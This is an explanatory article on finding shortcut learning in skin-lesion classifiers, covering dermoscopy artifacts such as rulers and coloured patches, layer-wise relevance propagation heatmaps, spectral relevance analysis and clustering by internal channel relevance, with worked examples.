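# Finding unexpected shortcuts in skin-lesion classifiers by clustering attribution maps

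## Skin images, classifiers and shortcuts

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that diagnoses a mole or other growth from a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled photographs. Some learn to rely on things in the photograph that have nothing to do with the disease, such as a ruler, a pen mark or a coloured sticker. Clustering attribution maps is a way to find these dependencies without guessing them beforehand. Software computes an attribution map for each of many images, showing which pixels drove the prediction. It then groups similar maps, and a person looks at the groups.

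### Dermoscopy and the ISIC archive

Dermatologists examine suspicious spots through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own lamp. Handheld models enlarge about ten times, according to *Magnified Dermoscopy in Skin Cancer and Infectious Skin Diseases*. The outermost layer of skin reflects and scatters so much light that the naked eye cannot see what lies below. *Diagnostics Using Non-Invasive Technologies in Dermatological Oncology* explains that a dermatoscope overcomes this with a film of liquid between device and skin, or with polarising filters, making pigment networks and blood vessels visible. Doctors look at colour and structure. A melanoma, the cancer of the pigment-producing cells, tends to be asymmetric and to contain many colours. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites clinical studies in which dermoscopy raised sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that an examination catches,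 from 70.5% to 82.6%.

Most research on automatic diagnosis uses pictures from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which began in 2013. In *From Principles to Practice*, the ISIC archive's administrator, Kurtansky, counts 1,203,229 images, 549,575 of them public. *IMA++* (2025) reports that more than 120,000 of the public images are dermoscopic. ISIC also runs competitions, and it reports that by 2018 the leading algorithms were consistently outperforming clinicians in studies that compared the two.

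The set that matters most here is the one for the 2019 competition. ISIC (2019) released 25,331 training images in eight diagnoses and kept a ninth category, "none of the others", for the test images alone. *SSD-KD* (2022) gives the counts:

| Diagnosis | What it is | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus | Benign mole | 12,875 |
| Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment-producing cells | 4,522 |
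| Basal cell carcinoma | Common skin cancer, often a translucent bump | 3,323 |
| Benign keratosis | Harmless brown, black or tan growth | 2,624 |
| Actinic keratosis | Rough, scaly patch on sun-exposed skin | 867 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | Cancer of the squamous cells | 628 |
| Vascular lesion | Malformation of blood vessels | 253 |
| Dermatofibroma | Benign fibrous growth | 239 |

Half the images show ordinary moles. The set combines earlier collections, including HAM10000, from Austria and Australia, and *BCN20000* (2019), from Barcelona. Each clinic had its own cameras and its own way of taking photographs, and traces of both remain in the images.

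### What else is in the pictures

An artifact is anything in a skin image that is not part of the skin's condition. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven kinds by hand in an earlier ISIC set: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) drew masks over and counted several of these kinds in the 2019 images.

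Wegley and colleagues found dark corners in 9,187 images, more than a third of the set. A dermatoscope has a round lens and a photograph is rectangular, so the picture may fade into shadow at its corners or sit inside a complete black circle. Rulers appear in 3,445 images, as straight-edged bars or rows of tick marks. Clinicians place rulers beside a lesion to record its size, and *CAMEO* (2026) points out that they measure the lesions that worry them, which ties the ruler to malignancy. Ink appears in 621 images, in black, purple, green, red or blue. It usually outlines an area of interest, though some runs over hair or the lesion itself.

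Hair appears as dark curved strands, sometimes so thin or faded that they resemble the texture of the lesion underneath. The gel that makes structures below the skin surface visible through the dermatoscope can trap air bubbles, and the edge of the gel film can show as a border. Coloured patches are the easiest to recognise. They are elliptical, look like stickers and are often near the edge of the frame. *S²COPE* (2026), a system that describes image features in words, produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" for them without being given any artifact names. Papers also call these objects band-aids, colour charts or colour calibration charts, but "coloured patch" is the neutral name.

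All of these artifacts are visible at a specific place in the image. Others have no location, such as a slight shift in colour or brightness between two scanners. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) treats artifacts without a location as a separate type. A method that works from pixel positions will have more trouble with them.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional neural network turns these numbers into one score per diagnosis through a series of layers, each working on the output of the layer before. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues, 2018) provides a convenient example, a small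 network trained on ISIC images with only eight convolutional layers.

The first of those layers has eight filters. A filter is a three-by-three grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products, and replaces any negative sum with zero. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right therefore gives a large result wherever the image darkens from left to right. Each filter's results form a new grid called a *channel* (or feature map), and each number in it is an *activation*.

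The second layer does the same to the eight channels of the first, and each later layer does the same to the channels of the one before. After every second layer, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. With the usual two-by-two window, four such steps take the grid from 224 by 224 down to 14 by 14, while the number of channels grows from 8 to 64. One position near the top thus summarises a wide area of the picture, and its channels can respond to whole structures. When Van Molle and colleagues laid the channels over the photographs, they found some that were active along the left border of a lesion, some that were active on its darker regions, and others that responded to hair, rulers, gel or reflections.

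The last few layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The final layer gives each class a score *z*, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class *k* is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all classes, so scores of 2 for benign and 0 for malignant become 88% and 12%. Larger networks work the same way. VGG16, a standard design used in several of the skin experiments, has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones.

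Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time so that it gives the right class of each labelled image a higher probability. Nothing in the procedure marks which pixels are lesion and which are ruler, so if a ruler helps to lower the error, the weights will shift towards detecting rulers. Networks can do this very well. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to detect each of their seven artifacts, and the ruler and patch detectors both reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 98.2, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

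An active ruler channel does not prove that the diagnosis depends on rulers, because later layers may give that channel almost no weight. Van Molle and colleagues cautioned that the channels they pictured do not explain any causal relation between a feature and the output.

### Clever Hans and the missed melanoma

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes tests in which he and others held up cards with numbers on them. In about half the trials, none of the people present could see the card. Hans tapped the right number 98% of the time when the questioner knew it and 8% of the time when nobody did. When he wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% of the time if he couldn't. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never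 looked at the cards. He was responding to head movements that the questioners didn't know they were making. They bent forward slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right count, which stopped it.

A classifier uses a *shortcut*, or Clever Hans strategy, when it predicts from a feature that is correlated with the label in the data but irrelevant to the diagnosis. Ordinary testing is poor at exposing shortcuts. Researchers often create separate training and test sets by randomly splitting a single collection of images, so any correlation in the training set is also in the test set.

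Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a clinic's test set has 1,000 images, and coloured patches occur only beside benign moles:

| | With patch | Without patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign mole | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Suppose also that the classifier outputs "benign" whenever there is a patch, and otherwise judges by the lesion, which gives the right answer three times in four. It gets all 400 patch images right, plus 300 of the other moles and 150 of the melanomas, for an accuracy of 85%. Judging by the lesion alone would have given 75%. The shortcut causes no errors on this test set, because no melanoma in it has a patch.

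Suppose the classifier is then used at a second clinic, identical except that half the melanomas also have a patch beside them. It labels all 100 of those melanomas benign. It catches 75 of the other 100, so it misses 125 melanomas in total, compared with 50 at the first clinic. Overall accuracy falls only from 85% to 77.5%, and a hospital might attribute that drop to a different camera.

The real data are just as lopsided. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, collected 21,804 images from the ISIC archive and found patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. They trained a VGG16 classifier on these images, then pasted patches into malignant test images without covering the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Patches also helped the classifier recognise benign images.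 It correctly classified 99.9% of benign images with a patch, 78.8% of the same images after software had painted skin over the patch, and 53.7% of benign images that had never contained one. The lesions beside patches were probably easier to classify to begin with, as Nauta and colleagues suspected, so the shortcut accounts for only part of the gap between 99.9% and 53.7%.

A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a missed melanoma keeps growing. The disease is highly treatable early on, but Kurtansky quotes five-year survival rates of 75% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 35% once it has reached distant ones. Artifacts that correlate with benign labels are therefore more worrying than those that correlate with malignant ones. The latter can still do harm, because a classifier that relies on rulers may underrate a melanoma photographed without one.

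Coloured patches are an unusually clear example of a shortcut, and others may be harder to see. Bissoto and colleagues found only modest correlations between their seven artifacts and the diagnosis. Yet networks trained and tested on ISIC images with a black box over the lesion, hiding at least 70% of the picture, still reached an AUC of 71.1. Replacing the remaining background with an average of the training images lowered the AUC to 59.8, which means much of the signal had come from outside the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the networks used subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. If they are right, a list of possible shortcuts that people compile by looking at the photographs will be incomplete.

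### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or heatmap, gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The oldest method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Other methods pass the score backwards through the layers, dividing it up along the way. Laid over the photograph in colour, the map may highlight the lesion or the ruler beside it. One map is quick to read, but reading 25,331 of them at ten seconds each would take seventy hours. A more serious problem is that a bright ruler in a single map could be a fluke, and the reader has to remember it until another appears. Checking a random hundred maps helps little with rare artifacts. At the rate Wegley and colleagues counted, such a sample would contain two or three images with ink, and in some of them the ink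 might have played no part in the prediction. Pahde and colleagues compare searching for such faults, without knowing in advance what they are, to looking for a needle in a haystack. Nauta and colleagues avoided reading maps by measuring the effect of the patch directly, which works only for an artifact that someone has already identified. Spectral relevance analysis uses a clustering algorithm to sort the maps before anyone reads them, so that fifty bright rulers can appear side by side.

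## How spectral relevance analysis groups heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a way to survey a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps of one class, links each one to those it most resembles, and uses the links to find groups of heatmaps.

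### Sharing out the score

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that takes the score a network gave to one class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, through the network's units to every pixel. The share each unit or pixel receives is its relevance.

Suppose a unit *j* already has relevance *R*ⱼ. Every unit *i* in the layer below contributed some amount *z*ᵢⱼ to it, typically *i*'s own activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The basic LRP rule splits *R*ⱼ in proportion to these contributions, and unit *i* collects its portions from all the units above it:

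*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₕ *z*ₕⱼ) · *R*ⱼ

Here *h* runs over all the units in *i*'s layer. A toy network with three pixels, two middle units and one output illustrates the rule. The left unit has an activation of 4, with 1 from the first pixel, 1 from the second and 2 from the third. The right unit also has an activation of 4, with 3 from the second pixel and 1 from the third. The class score is the left activation plus half the right one, or 4 + 2 = 6, so LRP gives the left unit a relevance of 4 and the right unit 2. The left unit passes 1, 1 and 2 down to the three pixels, and the right unit passes 1.5 to the second and 0.5 to the third. The pixels' total relevances are 1, 2.5 and 2.5.

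Those three numbers add up to 6, the score that LRP started with. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same at every layer. This property, called conservation of relevance, means that at the input layer Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*), where *p* runs over the pixels and *f*(*x*) is the class score. The heatmap therefore breaks the score down by pixel. If an image contains a ruler, the summed relevance of the ruler's pixels is, according to LRP, the ruler's part of the score for that class.

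The derivative-based maps described earlier don't divide up the score, so they lack this property. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with the derivative on a network that plays the video game Breakout. LRP put relevance on the ball, while the derivative was largest around it, where a ball would have changed the score most.

The basic rule can produce very large relevances when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4, a relevance of 1 is split into relevances of 5 and −4. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, but this loses a little relevance. The αβ-rule distributes relevance separately over the positive and negative contributions, then weights the two results by α and β, which add up to 1 so that the total relevance stays the same. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β =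 −1 for their image network, then added up each pixel's red, green and blue relevance to get one score per pixel.

Many different ways of dividing relevance satisfy conservation, however. The "flat" rule, for example, shares a unit's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of what they contributed, and still conserves the total. Two sets of rules can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same prediction, both with the right sum. Any errors in the chosen rules carry over into the clusters.

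### From heatmaps to a graph

Before comparing the heatmaps, Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each one and added up the relevance in every cell. Each heatmap became a set of 400 numbers, whatever the size and shape of the original photograph. The smaller maps are faster to process, and a shift of a few pixels between otherwise identical maps hardly matters. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results.

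The distance between two heatmaps is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding cells. Two maps are close if they have similar amounts of relevance in the same places. For each map, the software finds the *k* nearest others, where *k* is the natural logarithm of the number of images, rounded up. A class of 1,300 images therefore gives 8 neighbours per map. The software links two maps if either is among the other's nearest neighbours. In the matrix *A*, the entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise.

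This produces a graph, a set of points joined by links, in which each point is one heatmap. If the classifier recognises some images by one feature and some by another, heatmaps of the same kind should have many links to each other and few to the rest. The method is called "spectral" because it looks for these groups using the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

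The Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *A*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each point's number of links. To see why it is useful, give every heatmap *i* some number *v*ᵢ. Then

*v*ᵀ*Lv* = Σ (*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)²,

with the sum running over all linked pairs. The Laplacian therefore measures how much the numbers differ across links. If the graph falls into two parts with no links between them, giving 1 to every map in one part and 0 to every map in the other produces a total of exactly zero. Each separate part allows one assignment of this kind, and each such assignment corresponds to an eigenvalue of zero. Counting the zero eigenvalues therefore counts the separate groups.

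SpRAy uses the normalised Laplacian, *L*sym = *D*^(−1/2) *L* *D*^(−1/2), which corrects for some points having more links than others. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so analysts can compare them across classes with different numbers of images.

### An example with five heatmaps

Suppose a class of benign moles has five heatmaps, with the relevance on the lesion in maps 1, 2 and 3 and on a coloured patch in maps 4 and 5. Similarity is 1 between maps in the same group and 0 between maps in different groups, so maps 1, 2 and 3 have two links each, and maps 4 and 5 have one each. The normalised Laplacian has 1 on its diagonal, −½ for each pair among the first three maps, −1 for the pair 4 and 5, and 0 elsewhere.

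Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives zero, so two of its eigenvalues are 0. The matrix multiplies (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −2, 0, 0) by 1.5, and (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) by 2. In ascending order, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. A jump between neighbouring eigenvalues is called an *eigengap*. Here it comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two clusters.

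Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate groups. Suppose that map 3 has some relevance on a patch as well as on the lesion, which makes it slightly similar to map 4:

| Similarity of maps 3 and 4 | Eigenvalues | Gap after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.06, 1.48, 1.5, 1.96 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0, 0.35, 1.30, 1.5, 1.86 | 0.95 |

If any link joins the two groups, the graph is connected and only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. When the link is weak, the second eigenvalue stays close to zero. The largest gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, even if the link is at full strength. As more links join the groups, this gap shrinks until it no longer shows how many groups there are. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with four artificial groups of points, centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the standard deviation inside each group is 0.2, the four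 smallest eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4 they are no longer all zero, but the gap still clearly indicates four groups. At 0.8 the groups overlap too much to leave a distinct gap.

The eigenvalues suggest how many clusters there are, and the eigenvectors show which heatmaps belong to each. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix, and each row gives one heatmap's coordinates in the *spectral embedding*. In the unlinked example, the first two eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, replace the 400 numbers in each heatmap with two coordinates. Maps 1, 2 and 3 are at (0.58, 0), and maps 4 and 5 are at (0, 0.71). An ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means, which assigns points to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, can easily separate these two groups.

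Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that Lapuschkin and colleagues don't explain why they use spectral clustering instead of running k-means directly on the heatmaps. They suggest that the reason may be the shape of the clusters. K-means works best on compact, rounded groups, whereas spectral clustering follows links from neighbour to neighbour and can keep a long, curved group together. Heatmaps that highlight coloured patches at different positions along the edge of a photograph might form such a group, if there were enough images to fill in the positions in between.

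Every map gets *k* neighbours, even if it resembles no other map. A group of *k* or fewer maps must therefore have links to maps outside the group, so it can never be completely separate from the rest. This makes an artifact that occurs in only a handful of images harder to isolate.

The software also plots the heatmaps for a person to inspect, using t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a flat page so that neighbours in the data tend to stay neighbours. Each dot is one heatmap, coloured by cluster. Delzer and Bender give a simple example, in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from a set where half the zeros were red and everything else was white. The zeros form two separate clouds, one for those the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. Delzer and Bender had added the colour themselves, so they knew how to read the plot. In practice,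 somebody has to look through the images and heatmaps in a cluster and think of a description that fits them, without help from the algorithm.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics about small pieces of texture into a linear classifier. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the true cases above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

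About a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, a line of text at the bottom of the image. They come from the same online collection of horse pictures. In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the class "horse", the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and the fourth, and four clusters emerged:

- images in which the relevance was on a horse and rider;
- upright photographs in which it was on the source tag;
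- wide photographs in which it was on the source tag;
- images in which it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition.

One artifact thus produced two clusters, probably because the tag lands in different grid cells when the software squeezes upright and wide photographs into the same square. Clustering groups maps with similar layouts, so a person has to recognize that two layouts show the same artifact.

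For the neural network's heatmaps of the same photographs, however, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The largest gap was in the same place when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs themselves. A tag covers few pixels, so it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it can dominate a heatmap.

Editing the photographs confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. They attribute this reliance partly to the classifier's design. It divides each image into regions and gives each region its own features, which makes it easy to learn that something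 in the bottom left corner means "horse".

The hurdle photographs show how heatmaps can add to a count of right and wrong answers. Both classifiers detected horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, so comparing detection rates would have raised the suspicion that both used the hurdles. According to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier did. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horses, which were photographed from the front in mid-jump, and the riders' knees.

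The horse example is weaker as a discovery than it may seem, though, because Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual LRP heatmaps. SpRAy recovered it without prior information about it. That is a reasonable test of the method, but it doesn't show that clustering finds things that readers of heatmaps would miss.

The aeroplane class provides the better evidence. The neural network needs square images, so the software scaled each photograph down and filled the empty strips by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photographs, the filling was mostly plain blue sky. The eigenvalues for this class had several large gaps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues had earlier gone through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern.

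They then filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less than a random colour did. On photographs without any aeroplane, sky-blue strips raised the score. The effect was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which need strips at the top and bottom, than for the 900 or so upright ones, which need them at the sides. These results are consistent with the network treating smooth, sky-coloured edges as a sign of an aeroplane. The network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, which may be why nobody had noticed this secondary sign. The preparation of the data had created it, so people looking at the original photographs would not see it.

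### Ranking a thousand classes

With 20 classes, an analyst can look at every set of eigenvalues, but ImageNet, a common training set for general-purpose image networks, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. Anders, Marinč and colleagues, who include several members of the original team, adapted SpRAy to that scale in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis* (2019) and published an expanded journal version in 2022.

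Anders and colleagues compared full heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels instead of downsizing them first. They fixed the number of neighbours at 10, because smaller values broke the graph into fragments and larger ones changed little. For each class they computed only the 32 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which saves a great deal of time, and assigned cluster labels by running k-means on the resulting spectral embedding. They also drew the plot from this embedding, rather than from the matrix of links as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done, and found that clusters with different labels overlapped much less.

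The main addition is a *separability score*, written τ, which ranks the classes so that a person can start with the most promising. It uses Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical technique that looks for the direction along which groups lie far apart compared with their own width. Let *x* be the embedding coordinates of one heatmap, μₖ the mean of cluster *k* and μ the mean of the whole class. The scatter between clusters and the scatter within them are

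*B* = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

*W* = Σₖ Σ (*x* − μₖ)(*x* − μₖ)ᵀ,

where the inner sum in *W* runs over the heatmaps in cluster *k*. For a division into *K* clusters, the score is the largest ratio of the two that any direction *v* can achieve:

*J*(*K*) = max over *v* of (*v*ᵀ*Bv*) / (*v*ᵀ*Wv*)

This maximum is the largest eigenvalue λ in the equation *Bv* = λ*Wv*. Nobody knows the right number of clusters for each class beforehand, so Anders and colleagues let *K* run from 2 to 30 and took the mean:

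τ = (*J*(2) + *J*(3) + … + *J*(30)) / 29

Four points on a line illustrate the ratio of scatter between clusters to scatter within them. If one cluster has points at 0 and 1 and the other has points at 9 and 10, the scatter is 40.5 between clusters and 1 within them, so the ratio is 40.5. If the two inner points move to 3 and 7, the scatter between clusters falls to 24.5 and the scatter within them rises to 9, so the ratio drops to about 2.7.

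The class "laptop" had the highest τ, at 4.77. It contains a set of near-identical computer-generated pictures of one laptop, seen from the same angle. "Stethoscope" was next at 1.28, with a cluster that had relevance on strips at the top and bottom of the images. The lowest score was 0.41, for "sliding door". Anders and colleagues worked through clusters in this way and found a watermark in the bottom left corner of garbage truck photographs, a grey border around mountain bikes, a mannequin's wooden head above the shawls in the class "stole", and a jigsaw pattern digitally pasted over pictures of other things.

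A high τ only means that some heatmaps in a class differ sharply from the others. Sensible strategies can also differ sharply, and Anders and colleagues checked by hand how well the ranking predicts artifacts. τ also depends on class size. *W* is summed over heatmaps and *B* over clusters, so doubling the number of heatmaps without changing their distribution doubles *W*, leaves *B* the same and halves τ. This is harmless in ImageNet, where a class typically has about 1,300 training images. But the largest class in ISIC 2019 has more than fifty times as many images as the smallest, so τ as defined here would tend to favour the small classes.

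### Why the analysis takes one class at a time

Both groups ran SpRAy separately on each class. An LRP heatmap breaks down the network's score for one class, and Anders and colleagues always used the correct class, even for images that the network misclassified. A "melanoma" heatmap and a "benign mole" heatmap therefore break down different scores. If all the heatmaps go into one graph, the strongest division may simply be between diagnoses, which the labels already give.

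All images within a class share the same diagnosis, so if a network recognises some benign moles by the lesion and others by a coloured patch, that difference has a good chance of being the largest one left. Shortcuts are also tied to particular classes. Inked images are rare in the ISIC 2019 set as a whole, but they would be easier to find within a diagnosis that had more than its share of them.

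Building a separate graph for each class is also more practical, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of images. A class of 1,300 images has about 840,000 pairs, so a thousand such classes have about 840 million. A single graph of all 1.3 million images would have about 840 billion.

Because each class is analysed separately, an artifact that a network uses in several classes appears as several unconnected clusters. Some of these may be too small to stand out, and the analyst has to notice the connection. In a two-class problem, a network might also treat the absence of an artifact as evidence. Coloured patches never occur beside malignant lesions in the images that Nauta and colleagues collected, so the malignant heatmaps would show no patch even if its absence had helped to raise the score.

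### The same artifact in different places

Euclidean distance compares heatmaps position by position. This works well for watermarks and borders, which always appear in the same place, and is why the source tag formed such tight clusters. Artifacts that move around are harder to group, because two heatmaps with the same bright patch in opposite corners are no closer in Euclidean distance than two heatmaps of unrelated things.

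Anders and colleagues also tried the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. The plain Wasserstein distance measures how much work it would take to shift the relevance in one map, like a heap of earth, until it matches the other. The Gromov version compares only the distances between points inside each map, so moving, rotating or mirroring a shape makes no difference. It produced some plausible clusters, such as one of owls' faces and another of ring-necked snakes in which the head and bright collar were relevant. But people found it much harder to say what the members of a cluster had in common, and Anders and colleagues went back to Euclidean distance for the rest of their ImageNet study.

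This limitation matters for dermoscopy because, while black corners have a fixed position, rulers, ink and coloured patches appear in many places and at many angles. Summing the relevance over red, green and blue also discards information about colour, which may be a patch's most distinctive feature. An alternative is to cluster the relevance of the network's internal channels instead of the pixels, since some channels respond to a patch wherever it appears.

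## Grouping images by the internal features a classifier uses

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) warn that SpRAy may miss artifacts whose shape and position vary. One remedy is to compare channels instead of pixels, because a channel that detects a ruler's tick marks can detect them in any corner of the image.

### Two rulers in opposite corners

A small example shows the difference. Divide each heatmap into four quarters, and suppose that one photograph has all its relevance on a ruler in the top left and another has all of it on a ruler in the bottom right. The heatmaps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A common way to compare such lists is cosine similarity, which multiplies corresponding entries, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

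cos(*a*, *b*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, even if the numbers in one are all larger. No quarter is relevant in both ruler heatmaps, so their similarity is 0.

Now suppose a layer of the network has two channels, one that responds to tick marks and another that responds to dark blobs, which may be printed numerals on a ruler or clumps of pigment in a mole. The channel relevances are (0.9, 0.1) for the first photograph and (0.8, 0.2) for the second. Their cosine similarity is (0.72 + 0.02) / (0.906 × 0.825), or about 0.99.

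A third photograph has no ruler, but its lesion is in the top left, and a few short hairs slightly activate the tick-mark channel. Its heatmap is (1, 0, 0, 0) and its channel relevances are (0.1, 0.9).

| Photographs | Similarity by pixels | Similarity by channels |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler top left, ruler bottom right | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ruler top left, lesion top left | 1 | 0.22 |
| Ruler bottom right, lesion top left | 0 | 0.35 |

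By pixels, the closest match to the first ruler is a lesion. By channels, it is the other ruler.

Real heatmaps are less extreme, because a classifier that uses a ruler will usually use the lesion as well. Lesions tend to be near the centre of the frame, so heatmaps will show some relevance there whether or not the photograph contains a ruler. This central relevance therefore doesn't help tell the two kinds of photograph apart.

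### Latent relevance

*Latent relevance* is the relevance of an internal unit of the network rather than of a pixel. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced LRP, defines relevance for every layer, so LRP already computes latent relevance on its way to the pixels. In the toy network from the previous section, the middle units' relevances of 4 and 2 are latent relevances.

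In a convolutional layer, each channel is a grid, so it has a relevance at every position. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the third of ResNet50's four main blocks produces 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 positions, or 200,704 relevances. Comparing all of them would still penalise a ruler for moving, although the coarser grid makes small shifts matter less. Spatial max-pooling removes the position by keeping only the largest relevance in each channel:

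*r*ₖ = maxₚ *R*ₚₖ

Here *k* is the channel and *p* runs over its positions. Pooling leaves 1,024 numbers per photograph. In the ruler example, the tick-mark channel might have a relevance of 0.9 in its top left position for one photograph and 0.8 in its bottom right position for the other. After pooling, only the 0.9 and the 0.8 remain, without their positions.

Summing or averaging over positions would also discard location, but the result would depend on an object's size. A ruler that covers ten positions, each with a relevance of 0.1, has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 0.1. A ruler half as long has a sum of 0.5 and the same maximum. Max-pooling therefore treats the two rulers alike, which helps to group them. But the pooled values no longer add up to the class score, and a single position with a relevance of 0.3 gets a higher value than the long ruler even though it contributed less to the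 prediction.

Channels can also keep the colour information that pixel heatmaps lose, since separate channels can respond to green circles and orange circles. Rotation is harder to handle than shifts. A channel tolerates shifts because its filter slides across the image, but a filter for vertical tick marks may not respond to horizontal ones. The network has to learn to treat the two orientations alike, and it may do so only in its later layers.

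The choice of layer therefore matters. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which expands the ImageNet study described above, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) ran SpRAy on latent relevances at several depths of a VGG16 network, keeping the positions instead of pooling them. The separability score τ for "laptop" and "mountain bike" was highest at the pixels, as one would expect for near-identical laptops and a fixed grey border. For "swimming trunks" it peaked at an intermediate layer. They then left out one cluster at a time to see which contributed most to that peak. The top two clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, so the most separate cluster was not always a shortcut. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often accompany swimming trunks but aren't part of them.

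### What a channel responds to

A cluster of latent relevances is harder to interpret than a cluster of heatmaps. An analyst might learn that some photographs have high relevance in channel 361 without learning what the channel detects. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) developed a way to show in pictures what such channels detect.

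Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP from the class score down to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continues down to the pixels. This produces a heatmap of that channel's contribution to the prediction. In the toy network, keeping only the left middle unit gives the three pixels relevances of 1, 1 and 2, and keeping only the right one gives 0, 1.5 and 0.5. The two maps add up to the original heatmap of 1, 2.5 and 2.5, with the left unit supplying 4 of the 6 points. An ordinary heatmap adds all the channels' contributions together, so it can show that a region mattered but not whether its colour, texture or shape did.

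A heatmap of one photograph may still not be enough to identify the feature. For each channel, Achtibat and colleagues therefore collect the photographs in which it had the highest relevance and darken everything except the parts the channel used. They call this relevance maximisation. If a channel's pictures show a dozen fragments of ruler, a person can quickly recognise the feature as a ruler.

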